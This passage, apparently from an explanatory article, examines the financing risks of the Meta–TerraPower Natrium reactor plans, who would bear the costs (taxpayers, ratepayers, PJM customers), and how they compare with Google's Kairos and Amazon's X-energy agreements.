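If Meta or TerraPower cancelled the project before construction, the loss would be mostly development money, perhaps a few hundred million dollars. Once construction began, the owners and lenders could lose billions, because a half-built reactor is worth very little. If there were a federal loan, taxpayers would bear some of that loss. If a regulated utility owned the plant, its ordinary customers might also have to pay. In South Carolina, state law let a utility charge customers for two new reactors at VC Summer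 during construction, and customers are still paying for them even though they were never finished.

### Whether consumers pay for Meta's energy

Meta says it pays the full cost of the energy its data centres use, so that consumers don't bear it. This is plausible for its own electricity bills, and a tariff like Cheyenne's can enforce it. The claim would also be true of TerraPower's reactors if private owners built them and Meta bought all the power at a price that covered the cost.

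Consumers can pay more for electricity even if they cover none of Meta's costs. In PJM, power companies buy capacity at auction, and extra demand from data centres raises the price for everyone. PJM's market monitor has attributed billions of dollars in higher charges to data centres. New reactors would ease this pressure by adding supply, an advantage of the TerraPower deal over contracts with operating plants. But they would come too late to help for most of this decade, and they would not help PJM at all if TerraPower built them in Wyoming or Utah.

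Taxpayers would also contribute through the investment credit, on top of the $2 billion for Kemmerer. That may be good policy, since a proven reactor design would benefit many buyers besides Meta. But it means Meta's claim holds at best for household electricity bills, not for the whole cost of the reactors.

### Google's and Amazon's agreements

Google's agreement with Kairos Power starts with Hermes 2, a plant in Tennessee that will supply 50 MW to the grid, about 7% as much power as two Natrium reactors would produce. Kairos expects to finish it by 2030. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, will buy the electricity, and Google will take the clean-energy credits for its nearby data centres. Kairos also has up to $303 million from the Department of Energy, Shenk reports. Hermes 2 broke ground in April 2026 with a site, a permit and a buyer, so Google's first project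 is well ahead of Meta's.

Amazon has taken on a different risk by buying shares in X-energy as well as funding early work on the Cascade plant in Washington state. As a shareholder, it would profit if X-energy sold reactors to other customers, and could lose its investment if the company failed. Meta does not appear to own any of TerraPower, so it would gain little from Natrium's success elsewhere except lower prices on its own units.

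Amazon's position is otherwise much like Meta's. X-energy's federal money goes to Long Mott, not Cascade, and the company plans to apply for Cascade's construction permit in the first half of 2027, Nuclear News reports. But X-energy raised $1 billion when it went public in April 2026, according to Shenk, and can sell more shares to the public. TerraPower said in 2025 that it would stay private, so it depends on a smaller group of investors to keep funding it.

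### Signs that the money is in place

A new equity round would be encouraging only if TerraPower said how much of the money was for plants after Kemmerer. A purchase of existing shares, like KHNP's, would not count. A conditional loan commitment from the Department of Energy or the Korean bank would be stronger evidence, particularly if it named a site and an amount.

The decisive event would be financial close, when lenders and owners sign the agreements that release construction money. A 2032 finish requires construction to start in August 2028. If TerraPower has no power purchase agreement for Meta's first two units by early 2028, lenders are unlikely to be ready by then, and Meta or TerraPower's investors would have to pay for construction themselves.
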